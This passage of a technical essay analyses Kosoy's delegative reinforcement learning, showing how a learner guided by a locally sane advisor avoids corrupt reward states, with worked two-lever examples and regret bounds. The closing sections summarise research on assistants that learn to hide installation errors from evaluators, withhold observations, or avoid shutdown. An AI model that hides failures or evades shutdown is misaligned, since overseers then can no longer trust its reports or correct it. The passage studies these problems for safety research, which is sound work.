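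This gives the paper's guarantee, which holds whichever hypothesis is correct. The learner's regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with a probability that approaches 1 as γ does, the number of delegations is not much larger than order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the planning horizon becomes ten thousand times longer. The regret bound falls to a tenth and the delegation bound grows tenfold, so the bound on the share of rounds the advisor has to handle falls by a factor of a thousand. The designers have to fix γ in advance because η and T depend on it.

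The constants in front of these powers are large enough to matter. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an ε of 0.1, this requires a planning horizon of about 90 trillion rounds, even under the generous assumptions that the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and that recoverable mistakes lose no reward. Kosoy's bound on the average regret across hypotheses falls below 1 at about 900,000 rounds. The true regret may be far smaller than either bound, but for problems of realistic size the theorem mainly shows that regret eventually vanishes.

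Kosoy's result also depends heavily on the finite list of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, any algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if there were no catastrophes. Kosoy's list similarly restricts the possible advisors. It also keeps the Bayesian update manageable. Plaut and colleagues describe this kind of update in their 2025 paper as intractable without strong assumptions.

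Their own algorithm needs no list of candidate environments and allows infinitely many states. It assumes instead that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and the agent asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal. Kosoy's learner approaches the optimum even with a mediocre advisor, but only if that advisor never makes an irreversible mistake.

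### What the 2019 theorem assumes about rewards

Kosoy's main theorem assumes that no states are corrupt and that all the hypotheses share the same reward function. The hypotheses can still disagree about where an action leads and what the advisor will do. Since the learner always observes its state, it learns nothing more from the reward, so the update in step 5 uses only states and the advisor's actions.

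The theorem therefore does not contradict the impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues. That proof relies on mirror environments with opposite true rewards, which a single shared reward function rules out. A learner running Kosoy's algorithm with a reward function that was wrong about the shower would step in as soon as the advisor's behavior showed that doing so was safe.

Kosoy had already worked out an extension to corruption but left it out of the paper for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work. The extension appears in a 2017 essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which replaces the sane advisor with a locally sane one, whose actions in uncorrupt states never lead to a corrupt state.

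## Treating corrupt states as states never to enter

The learner in Kosoy's 2019 paper stays out of traps because it takes only actions that its advisor might take. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* applies the same rule to corruption. In each hypothesis, some states are labeled "corrupt", and the learner plans as if these states were traps worth nothing. If the advisor never leads the learner into a corrupt state, the learner will almost certainly never enter one on its own, so it never has to interpret a reward it cannot trust.

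For this to work, the advisor has to meet certain conditions, which Kosoy states in terms of how much reward an action loses.

### Three sizes of loss

Kosoy sorts losses by how quickly they shrink as γ approaches 1. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. For γ close to 1, the value of doing so is a series in powers of 1 − γ:

Q(s, a, γ) = Q⁰(s, a) + Q¹(s, a) × (1 − γ) + ½ Q²(s, a) × (1 − γ)² + …

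Q⁰ is the long-run value, which matters however far ahead the learner plans. An action that leads to a trap has a lower Q⁰ than the best action available. A fixed number of wasted rounds leaves Q⁰ unchanged and lowers Q¹, because ten lost rounds matter less in a run of a million than in a run of a hundred. Q² reflects smaller losses still, such as getting the same rewards slightly later. Some illustrative cases:

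| What the learner gets | First term affected | Loss at γ = 0.99 | Loss at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever instead of 1 forever | Q⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 0 instead of 1 for ten rounds | Q¹ | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 0 and then 1, instead of 1 and then 0 | Q² | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

This gives three sets of actions for each state, each contained in the one before. A⁰(s) contains the actions with the highest Q⁰, which are those that avoid traps. A¹(s) contains the actions in A⁰(s) with the highest Q¹, and A²(s) contains the actions in A¹(s) with the highest Q². An action in A¹(s) counts as near-optimal here because at worst it loses about as much reward as a short delay would.

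*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces the ranking of policies by successive terms of such a series to Blackwell, who used the first terms in 1962, and to Veinott, who defined a sequence of increasingly strict criteria in 1969. In a problem with finitely many states, a late enough criterion in the sequence selects exactly the policies that are optimal for every γ close enough to 1. A sane advisor in Kosoy's 2019 paper must sometimes take an action that is optimal in this strict sense, whereas in the 2017 essay an action in A¹(s) is enough.

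### The locally sane advisor

Let U be the set of uncorrupt states. The learner must start in one of them. Kosoy calls an advisor locally ε-sane if the following holds in every uncorrupt state the learner can reach:

- None of the actions the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state.
- None of them destroys long-run value.
- The advisor takes some near-optimal action with a probability greater than ε.
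- Some near-optimal action, whether or not the advisor ever takes it, is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state.

Formally, let h be the history so far, s the state it has led to, and σ(a | h) the probability that the advisor takes action a after that history. Let T(U | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to a state in U. If s is in U, then:

1. T(U | s, a) = 1 for every action a with σ(a | h) > 0;
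2. every action a with σ(a | h) > 0 is in A⁰(s);
3. σ(a | h) > ε for some action a in A¹(s);
4. T(U | s, a) = 1 for some action a in A²(s).

The definition is local because it constrains the advisor only in uncorrupt states, where the advisor must have zero chance of leading the learner into corruption. Kosoy concedes that the definition is still unrealistic for people.

The last condition concerns the environment more than the advisor. Suppose a house robot can reach the kitchen only by walking through the shower that short-circuits its reward sensor. If the best thing it can do is bake cakes, the best policy passes through a corrupt state, and no advisor can be locally sane in that house. The condition could hold if the house also had an equally short route through the hallway.

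This condition is also slightly stronger than what the other conditions imply. If the advisor sometimes takes a near-optimal action and never leads to corruption, then some action in A¹(s) stays within U. The definition requires such an action in the smaller set A²(s), for a technical reason that appears in the proof.

### When hypotheses may disagree about rewards

Each hypothesis in the essay describes an environment with its own states and transitions, and specifies the true reward in each state, the set of uncorrupt states and the advisor's policy. The learner need not observe the state directly, because each hypothesis also includes a rule that converts the history of actions and observations into a state.

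This matters when corruption affects the learner's observations as well as its rewards. In the tomato-watering environment, after an agent uses the bucket, its history still contains the step where it went there, so a hypothesis can classify the current state as corrupt even though all the tomatoes look watered.

The hypotheses have to meet one further condition. Take any two hypotheses on the list, k and j, and any history h that is possible under both. If the state after h is uncorrupt under both hypotheses, they must assign it the same reward:

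rₖ(h) = rⱼ(h)

A simple way to meet this condition is to include the observed reward in the learner's observations and have every hypothesis equate observed and true reward in the states it classifies as uncorrupt. Two hypotheses can then assign different true rewards to a state, such as 1 and 0 to the left-hand room, only if at least one of them classifies that state as corrupt. The condition excludes a pair of hypotheses that both classify the kitchen as uncorrupt but interpret its sensor's reading of 0.8 as true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2.

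### Replacing the corrupt states

The ordinary guarantee requires a sane advisor and a single reward function for all hypotheses. To meet both requirements, Kosoy changes the environment in each hypothesis as follows:

1. Keep the uncorrupt states, with their rewards and the transitions among them.
2. Remove all the corrupt states and add one new state with a reward of 0 and no way out.
3. Redirect every transition that led to a corrupt state so that it leads to the new state instead.

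The substitute environment replaces all corrupt states with one new state, the sink. If an action originally led to an uncorrupt state with probability 0.7 and to two corrupt states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, it now leads to the sink with probability 0.3. This changes only the learner's list of hypotheses, not the real environment. Hypotheses can disagree about which states are corrupt, so a state may remain in one substitute environment and disappear from another.

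The substitutes can all share one reward function. A history of ordinary observations is possible in a substitute only if every state along the way is uncorrupt under that substitute's hypothesis. If two substitutes both allow a history, the agreement condition gives it the same reward in both. The sink has a reward of 0 in every substitute.

It remains to show that a locally sane advisor is sane in the substitute. The first step is to compare the best attainable value from an uncorrupt state in the substitute and in the original:

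- The value in the substitute is never higher, because the only change was to replace whatever the corrupt states offered with a reward of 0 forever.
- It is also hardly any lower. By the fourth condition, a policy can stay among the uncorrupt states by choosing an action from A²(s) every time. Each such choice loses at most order (1 − γ)³. Over a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, this adds up to at most order (1 − γ)², which is too small to affect the first two terms of the series.

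The advisor's own actions lead only to uncorrupt states, so their Q⁰ and Q¹ are also the same in the substitute as in the original. Replacing the corrupt states cannot raise the value of any other action. The advisor's actions that avoided traps in the original therefore still avoid them in the substitute, and those that were near-optimal remain so. In the sink, all actions are equally good, so any behavior there counts as sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions, which the proof assumes.

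This argument explains why the fourth condition refers to A²(s). Suppose that two routes return the learner to its starting point. The corrupt route yields a reward of 1 and then 0, and the clean route yields 0 and then 1. Taking the clean route once loses only (1 − γ)², so this choice is in A¹(s), though not in A²(s). Taking it every time loses about (1 − γ)/2, which is enough to change Q¹ elsewhere in the environment. An action that is near-optimal in the original environment might then not be near-optimal in the substitute, and the advisor might not be sane there.

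### Running the ordinary algorithm

The learner can now run essentially the ordinary algorithm on the list of substitutes. It draws a new hypothesis every T rounds and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold η. The essay sets T to about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) and η to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so when γ is 0.9999, T is about 10 and η is 0.1.

These settings suit only short lists of hypotheses or very long planning horizons. With 100 hypotheses, each starts with a probability of 0.01, so the threshold has to be below 0.01. Under the essay's formula, a threshold that low requires a planning horizon of more than 100 million rounds.

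The method depends entirely on keeping the learner out of corrupt states, because the learner can't detect corruption after entering one. In a substitute, entering a corrupt state produces a special observation that marks the sink, but the real environment never sends this observation. If the learner did enter a corrupt state, it would get an ordinary observation, and it would reject the correct hypothesis because that hypothesis's substitute gives the observation a probability of 0. In the two-lever example, a robot that entered the corrupt room without the advisor's help would conclude that the room was genuine.

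### Why the guarantee carries back to the real environment

The ordinary theorem limits the learner's regret in the substitute, but the designers care about true reward in the real environment. Under the correct hypothesis, let G be the learner's value in the real environment and G′ its value in the substitute. Let V and V′ be the best values that any policy can attain in the two environments. Three facts connect them:

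- V′ − G′ is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), by the ordinary theorem.
- G is at least G′. The real environment and the substitute behave identically until the learner enters a corrupt state. From then on, the substitute gives a reward of 0 in every round, and the true reward cannot be lower than that.
- V − V′ is at most of order 1 − γ, because the learner can avoid all corrupt states at very little cost.

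The learner's regret in the real environment is V − G. Since G is at least G′, this regret is at most V − G′, which equals (V − V′) + (V′ − G′). Both parts tend to zero as γ approaches 1, but V − V′, the part due to avoiding corruption, does so much faster. When γ is 0.9999, (1 − γ)^(1/4) is 0.1 while 1 − γ is 0.0001, although the theorem doesn't specify the constants that multiply these terms.

Corollary 2 of *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* applies when the list of hypotheses is finite, the advisor in each hypothesis is locally ε-sane, and the hypotheses meet the agreement condition. The learner's regret is then at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), whichever hypothesis is correct. This is the same rate as in the problem without corruption, and it corresponds to a total loss of at most order n^(3/4) over n rounds.

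The corollary measures regret against the best policy in the real environment, including policies that pass through corrupt states, so regret includes whatever the learner loses by avoiding those states. The learner must do nearly as well as a policy chosen with exact knowledge of what each corrupt state is worth and free to use it. The fourth condition makes this possible by ensuring that such a policy has almost nothing to gain from corrupt states.

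Corollary 3 extends the result to an infinite list of hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The regret still tends to zero under each hypothesis, but the corollary gives no rate. The learner can achieve this by considering only the first few hypotheses at any given γ and adding more as γ approaches 1. If hypothesis 1,000 is correct, this learner has no guarantee until γ is high enough for it to consider that hypothesis. Both corollaries require every environment on the list to have finitely many states. Kosoy expected the results to extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all of them.

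### The two-lever example with an advisor

In the two-lever example, the robot earns a true reward of 0.5 per round in the hall, 1 in the genuine room and 0 in the corrupt one. Without help, its worst-case regret is at least 0.495 when γ is 0.99.

Now suppose that it has an advisor who pulls the good lever with a probability of 0.2 in each round and otherwise stays in the hall. (These numbers are illustrative.) The two hypotheses describe the advisor as follows:

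| Hypothesis | Pulls left | Pulls right | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the left room is genuine | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2: the right room is genuine | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With ε = 0.1, this advisor is locally sane under both hypotheses. The robot starts in the hall, which is uncorrupt, and neither staying there nor pulling the good lever ever leads to the corrupt room. Staying also loses no long-run value, because the robot can still pull the good lever in the next round. The advisor pulls the good lever, which is the optimal action, with probability greater than ε. That lever also satisfies the fourth condition, since it always leads to the genuine room. In that room, every action has the same result.

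The hypotheses also meet the agreement condition. The hall is the only state that is uncorrupt under both hypotheses, and its reward is 0.5 under both. The reward in each room differs between the hypotheses, but each room is corrupt under one of them, so the condition does not apply there.

The left lever leads to the sink in hypothesis 2's substitute, and the right lever does in hypothesis 1's, so the best plan is to pull right under hypothesis 2 and left under hypothesis 1. Suppose hypothesis 1 is correct. If the learner draws hypothesis 1, its best action is to pull left, but the advisor would never do that under hypothesis 2, so the learner delegates. If it draws hypothesis 2, its best action is to pull right, which the advisor would never do under hypothesis 1, so the learner delegates again. Staying would be safe under both hypotheses, but it isn't the best action under either.

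When the advisor stays, the learner gains no information, because staying has probability 0.8 under both hypotheses. The learner therefore delegates in every round until the advisor pulls a lever, which takes five delegations on average and more than 20 in about 1 percent of runs. When the advisor pulls left, the probability of hypothesis 2 falls to 0. The robot then enters the left room and observes a reward of 1, the same reward it would have observed in the corrupt room. Because it has already ruled out hypothesis 2, it can treat the reward as genuine and needs no more advice.

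To calculate the regret, let w be the learner's value when it starts in the hall. It earns 0.5 in the first round. After that, it is in the genuine room with probability 0.2 and still in the hall with probability 0.8:

w = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × w)

Solving this gives w ≈ 0.976. A robot that knew which lever to pull would get 0.995, so the regret is about 0.019 under either hypothesis. Almost all of the regret comes from waiting. On average, the advisor stays in the hall four times before it pulls the lever, and the robot loses half a unit of reward each time.

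With γ = 0.999, the same calculation gives a regret of about 0.002. A robot without an advisor would still have a worst-case regret of almost 0.5. In this example, regret falls roughly in proportion to 1 − γ, which is much faster than the theorem guarantees.

A robot that always delegated would earn just as much in this example, since its only important decision is the one the advisor makes. The learner does better if the genuine room sends the robot back to the hall after each round, while the corrupt room still locks. The best policy is then to pull the good lever on every return to the hall. The learner does this by itself once it has seen the advisor pull the lever, and its regret is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A robot that always delegated would keep waiting for an advisor that pulls the lever only one time in five, and its regret would be about 0.17.

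### Whether the environment has to be ergodic

In a comment on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Michael Cohen argued that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments. He pointed to a line in the proof that assumes every state is reachable from the starting state and discards any that are not. He noted that discarding them could leave just one state.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. Once a policy is fixed, an environment becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not get caught in a cycle. They call an environment ergodic if, under every policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, the states form a single group that the process keeps revisiting.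 No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so an advisor that avoids traps would be of little use if the result covered only ergodic environments.

But Kosoy's proof requires only that the learner can reach each state from the start, not that it can get from each state to every other. In the two-lever example, the robot can reach both rooms from the hall, but it can't return to the hall or move between the rooms. The example is therefore not ergodic. It fails even the loosest such condition that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, in which the learner must be able to move freely among all the states except those it is bound to leave for good.

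Baumann and colleagues' example of a delivery robot also shows the difference. The robot can take a slower route that is always safe, or a fast route through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys it. The fast route averages about 89 points per trip against 80 for the slower one, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed. This environment isn't ergodic, because a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, but Kosoy's result can still apply. A single trip through the crowd lowers the robot's expected long-run value by 1 percent, so a sane advisor always takes the safe route.

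The line that Cohen quoted deals with a technical mismatch. Kosoy's conditions on the advisor apply to histories that can occur, but the comparison between an environment and its substitute requires every uncorrupt state to have an action that avoids corruption. The conditions don't cover states that no history can reach, so Kosoy removes those states, which doesn't change the value of any policy. If only one state is left, the learner could never have left its starting state, and every policy has a regret of 0.

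Cohen also questioned the essay's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. That remark was too broad, since other bounds instead assume there are no traps, as Kosoy's 2019 paper notes.

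## What the advisor's choices reveal that rewards and observations cannot

In the two-lever example, the robot gets the same readings whichever room is genuine. But a locally sane advisor pulls only the good lever, so the robot can learn which room is corrupt from the advisor's choices.

### Where the impossibility proof stops applying

The impossibility proof of Everitt and colleagues works only if every history of states, actions and observed rewards is equally likely in an environment and its mirror. Delegation adds the advisor's action to the history. The following table compares the two cases for the two-lever example, with γ at 0.99 and an advisor who pulls the good lever one time in five.

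| | Rewards only | With a locally sane advisor |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards of each state under the two hypotheses | Add up to 1 | Add up to 1 |
| Probability of each history | Same under both | Different once the advisor pulls a lever |
| Where the robot ends up | Same place, with the same probability | Left room under hypothesis 1, right room under hypothesis 2 |
| Robot's values under the two hypotheses | Add up to 1 | Add up to about 1.95 |

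The extra entry would not help if the advisor could behave in any way. If the class of environments contained every combination of environment and advisor, then for each environment with an advisor who favors the left lever, it would also contain the mirror environment with an advisor who behaves identically. Each history would again have the same probability in both, and the bound would apply again. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that decoupled feedback does not, without further assumptions, let the learner distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

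So the theorem still holds, but its premise that anything is possible no longer does, because *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* assumes a link between what the advisor does and which states are corrupt.

The conditions of Corollary 2 in that essay also exclude most complete mirrors before the advisor acts. If the sensor in the hall works, the mirror environment inverts it, so the mirror starts in a corrupt state, which the corollary's conditions rule out. A hypothesis could still classify the hall as uncorrupt in both environments, but then the agreement condition would require the hall to have the same true reward in both. Because the mirror changes a true reward of r to 1 − r, the two match only at 0.5. The two-lever example meets the conditions because the hall's true reward is 0.5.

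Other pairs of hypotheses might still predict identical histories, including the advisor's actions. It follows from the conditions that such a pair does no harm:

1. The learner starts in a state that is uncorrupt under both hypotheses.
2. The advisor's actions never lead to a state that is corrupt under either hypothesis. A learner that takes only actions the advisor might take therefore stays in states that are uncorrupt under both.
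3. The hypotheses agree on the reward in all these states, so any policy limited to the advisor's possible actions earns the same under both.
4. The advisor sometimes takes a near-optimal action in each of these states. The best policy of this limited kind therefore has a regret of at most order 1 − γ under both hypotheses.

The learner cannot tell the two hypotheses apart, but one policy is nearly optimal for both, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. In a mirror pair, by contrast, the best policy for one environment is the worst for the other.

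### What happens without each assumption

Small variations on the two-lever example show that each assumption in this argument matters. The variations and their numbers are illustrative, and γ is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose the advisor pulls each lever with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in the hall, whichever room is genuine. Every history then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the robot's worst-case regret is at least 0.495, as it was without an advisor. The same bound applies if the advisor never touches a lever. That advisor is safe, but it never takes a near-optimal action, so the robot cannot learn which lever is good.

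The robot also has to start in an uncorrupt state, because local sanity puts no limits on the advisor in corrupt ones. Suppose somebody tampered with the line to the advisor before the first round, so that every delegation in the hall pulls the left lever. Delegating then has the same result under both hypotheses, and the bound of 0.495 applies again. The substitute environment doesn't help either, because with the hall corrupt it would begin in the sink, where the best attainable value is 0 and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as possible is worthless. Designers may find this assumption easier to satisfy than the others. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a laboratory where the designers have made it virtually certain that rewards are not corrupted.

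A different problem arises if the robot must pass through a corrupt state to reach the only good outcome. Suppose the hall has a single lever, which opens a passage with a faulty sensor and a true reward of 0. One round later, the robot reaches a room where the true reward is 1 forever. Crossing at once has a value of about 0.985. But an advisor who avoids corrupt states stays in the hall, and so does a robot that plans as if the passage were the sink. Staying has a value of 0.5, so the robot's regret is about 0.485, and it rises towards 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

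A robot that knew this environment could cross the passage. But suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, under which the far room is corrupt, has a true reward of 0 and has no way out. The advisor stays in the hall and the sensors would give the same readings under both hypotheses, so no learner can have a worst-case regret below about 0.245.

Corruption may also occur no matter what the learner does. If the robot's sensors have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in each round, no action is certain to lead to an uncorrupt state, so no advisor can be locally sane. The substitute environment gives a reward of 0 in every round after the failure. In that environment, a room with a true reward of 1 still has a value of 0.9999 when γ is 0.99, but only 0.5 when γ is 0.999999. MIRI wrote in its announcement of the 2019 paper that, given certain assumptions, a delegative learner will never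 have its reward or advice channel tampered with. One of those assumptions is that the learner can always choose an action that rules out tampering.

The agreement condition matters even without corruption or locked doors. Suppose the robot can move freely between the hall and the two rooms, and both hypotheses classify all three as uncorrupt. The hall is worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. The left room is worth 1 and the right room 0 under hypothesis 1, and these values are swapped under hypothesis 2, but the robot reads 1 in both rooms. An advisor who picks one of the three places at random in each round is locally sane under both hypotheses, because no move is irreversible and the advisor makes the best move with probability one third. Neither the advisor's choices nor the readings distinguish the hypotheses, so the worst-case regret is again at least 0.495.

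The learner uses the advisor's choices to determine which actions are safe, and the rewards to determine which safe actions are good. If hypothesis 1 instead classified the right room as corrupt and hypothesis 2 the left, a locally sane advisor could never enter the corrupt room, so the learner could tell from the advisor's choices which hypothesis was true.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* contains an even simpler example of rewards that a learner cannot discover. Two hypotheses call for different actions, but every action produces the same observation, so the learner cannot find out by experiment whether the reward in a given round was 0 or 1. The problem is unlearnable even though every mistake is reversible.

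Finally, the true environment must be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the left room is corrupt, but the designers supplied only two hypotheses, and the room is genuine in both. The advisor pulls the left lever 20 percent of the time under one and 50 percent under the other. Since both give the advisor some chance of pulling left, the robot pulls left in the first round without asking. Its regret is 0.99, and every later reading of 1 fits both hypotheses.

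Unexpected advice would not necessarily stop such a learner. If the advisor takes an action that every remaining hypothesis rules out, the delegation routine in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* resets all the hypotheses to equal probabilities and continues. This is enough for the proof, because the situation cannot arise while the correct hypothesis is among those remaining.

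A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true environment, but it weakens the guarantee. Kosoy's 2019 regret bound for environments without corruption grows with the number of hypotheses N as N^(3/2) × (ln N)^(1/4), so going from 100 hypotheses to 200 nearly triples the bound if nothing else changes.

### Corrupted observations

In a corrupt state, the robot's camera, its reward sensor and its line to the advisor might all fail. The guarantee can still hold because the learner decides whether to enter the state before any of them fails. The substitute environment only keeps information about which actions lead to corrupt states, so a hypothesis can be wrong about what the learner would observe in one without changing what the learner does. In the tomato-watering environment, for example, a hypothesis has to identify the bucket as the way into a corrupt state, but not predict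 what the tomatoes would look like afterwards.

In uncorrupt states, however, the learner has to know which state it is in and what the advisor did. Consider the version of the two-lever example in which the genuine room sends the robot back to the hall after each round, while the corrupt room locks. Suppose the two rooms look alike and the robot's camera swaps left and right when it records the advisor's action. The advisor pulls the left lever, which is the good one, but the robot records a pull on the right. It rules out the correct hypothesis, pulls the right lever on its next turn and locks itself in the corrupt room, losing nearly all of the 0.75 per round it could have earned.

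Random errors would do less damage. Suppose the camera misreads one pull in ten, independently each time, and both hypotheses include this error rate. Each recorded pull favors one hypothesis over the other by 9 to 1, and three matching records reduce the probability of the disfavored hypothesis from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. Kosoy's theorems do not cover this case, because they assume the learner sees the advisor's action exactly.

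A learner that ignores rewards still depends on its observations. In one part of their analysis, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent never observes rewards and gets feedback only by asking its mentor. False rewards cannot mislead this agent, but it decides whether to ask by measuring how close its current state is to states it has already asked about. If a faulty sensor made an unfamiliar state look familiar, the agent would act alone when it most needed help.

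### A human whose actions the learner misperceives

Everitt and colleagues' Example 21 describes a learner that misperceives a person's actions rather than a reward. The setting is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer it from the person's actions. Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether such a machine is vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that it has no incentive to corrupt its observations, since it uses them only as evidence. Others argued that this evidence can mislead it just as a false reward can.

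The example has two states. In either state, the machine can move to state 1, move to state 2 or wait. If it waits in state 2, the person's action affects what happens next. The person can choose h₁, which is more likely to lead to state 1, or h₂, which is less likely to. The machine considers two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis 1: the person prefers state 1, and state 2 is corrupt. When the person takes h₁ in state 2, the machine perceives h₂. The action h₁ leads to state 1 half of the time.
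- Hypothesis 2: the person prefers state 2, and neither state is corrupt. The person takes h₂ in state 2, and the machine perceives it correctly. The action h₂ leads to state 1 half of the time.

Whenever the machine waits in state 2, it perceives h₂ and then ends up in state 1 half of the time. This is true under both hypotheses, so the machine cannot tell them apart by waiting. In state 1, the person's action does not affect whether the machine moves to state 2, so it reveals nothing about which state the person prefers. If the machine considers corruption unlikely, it concludes that the person prefers state 2 and stays there permanently. Under hypothesis 1, this gives it the highest possible regret.

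With delegation, the person instead chooses for the machine in state 1 of this example. The original example doesn't specify rewards, so the following derivation adds them. Suppose state 1 has a true reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses, and state 2 has a true reward of 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. The observed reward in state 2 is 1 under both. These numbers match the person's preferences and satisfy the agreement condition. The machine starts in state 1, which is uncorrupt under both hypotheses.

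Under hypothesis 1, a locally sane person never chooses to move to state 2, because it is corrupt. Under hypothesis 2, moving there is the best choice, so the person must choose it with at least a small fixed probability. Suppose this probability is 0.2 and the person otherwise stays in state 1.

| What the machine observes | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives h₂ after waiting in state 2 | 1 | 1 |
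| Then finds itself in state 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person moves to state 2 after a delegation in state 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Person stays in state 1 after a delegation there | 1 | 0.8 |

If the person moves to state 2, hypothesis 1 is false, and the machine can safely stay in state 2. If the person keeps choosing state 1, hypothesis 2 gradually becomes less likely. Starting from one half, its probability falls below 1 percent after 21 delegations. These delegations do no harm if hypothesis 1 is correct, since the machine is in the better state throughout.

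Even if the machine misperceived the person's choice in state 1, it could also infer that choice from the state it reached next, because moving to state 2 always succeeds. It would need to know which state it had reached. The original example doesn't allow this check, because the person's choices affect events only in the state where the machine misperceives them.

The derivation relies on the person never entering state 2 under hypothesis 1. A real person might do so occasionally, since the machine can go straight back and the mistake does little harm. If the person made this mistake in 1 percent of delegations, a move to state 2 would favor hypothesis 2 by 20 to 1 instead of proving it. The person would also no longer be locally sane, and Corollary 2 would not apply.

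### Hidden states

In both Kosoy's 2019 paper and the 2017 essay, each history leads to exactly one state under a given hypothesis, so neither result covers a state that stays hidden even from a learner with perfect memory. Everitt and colleagues also leave this case open.

Suppose that after each visit to a genuine room, the robot returns at random to one of two halls that look the same to it. The left lever is good in one hall and the right lever in the other, and the bad levers lead to locked corrupt rooms. The advisor can tell the halls apart, so the robot learns from the advisor's choice of lever which hall it was in. This doesn't help on the robot's next return, so it has to delegate every time it comes back.

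If the hall also has a sign that identifies it but takes one round to read, the robot's best plan is to read the sign and then pull the lever. An advisor who already knows which hall it is has no reason to read the sign, so the robot never learns from the advisor that reading is safe. The robot's rule against taking actions the advisor would never take then prevents it from finding out which hall it is in. One could require the advisor to sometimes do what would be best for someone who knew only what the robot knows, but the advisor would then have to ignore what they can see. To extend the definition of a sane advisor to hidden states, one has to specify whose information determines the best action.

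*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* deals with part of this problem: rewards that the learner does not perceive but can estimate by running an experiment. In one example, a machine shapes scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check its work, but doing so ruins the shape. The essay proves a regret bound for environments without traps, assuming the learner sees its state, though it may not know what that state is worth.

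The essay suggests combining this approach with delegation and lists assumptions under which a regret bound seems plausible, "or some variant thereof". One assumption is that the procedure for estimating the reward is known to be safe. The essay leaves the proof to future work, so the assumptions needed for hidden states remain unsettled. It describes delegation as converging to the best policy given the advisor's beliefs, so the learner has no protection against a corrupt state that the advisor does not know is corrupt.

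### People who see less than the machine

Research since 2024 has also examined the opposite case, in which the machine sees more than the person guiding it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving feedback see only part of the system's behavior. This method infers a reward from people's comparisons of the system's behavior, then trains the system to maximize that reward.

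In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software while an evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can discard error messages, so a log without any message could mean that it skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator underestimates the chance of a hidden failure, the assistant learns during training to hide errors. They call this deceptive inflation because the assistant scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its work.

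Telling the training program exactly what the evaluator believes does not always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the values it assigns to the two cases, and a reward function that strongly favors hiding errors can fit all the feedback. As in a mirror environment, the data are the same under each possible goal, even though the goals require different behavior.

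Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

Delegation might help here, because the administrator would choose the command instead of judging the log. If administrators never hide error messages during an installation, a delegating assistant would not learn that hiding them is acceptable, even if an empty log would have looked fine to them. The administrator would have to understand what each command does, but not work out afterwards what happened. This protection would disappear if the administrator sometimes hid messages for good reasons in the same situation.

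A machine can also change what the person sees before asking for advice. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person sometimes does best by giving that person less information. It might do so to signal something only it knows, to find out what the person wants, or to make a decision easier for someone prone to errors. The second reason disappears if the person can communicate their preferences directly.

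This matters for delegation because the learner acts on its own between requests for advice. A locally sane advisor has to be safe after every history that leads to an uncorrupt state, whatever the learner did to get there. A person who would avoid the corrupt room when they can see the hall clearly might not avoid it after the robot has blocked their view.

The machine may also have information about a danger that the person cannot see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI system that can either avoid shutdown or let a person decide whether to switch it off. When the system has information the person lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Limited communication can make the system defer less often, because it allows new strategies.

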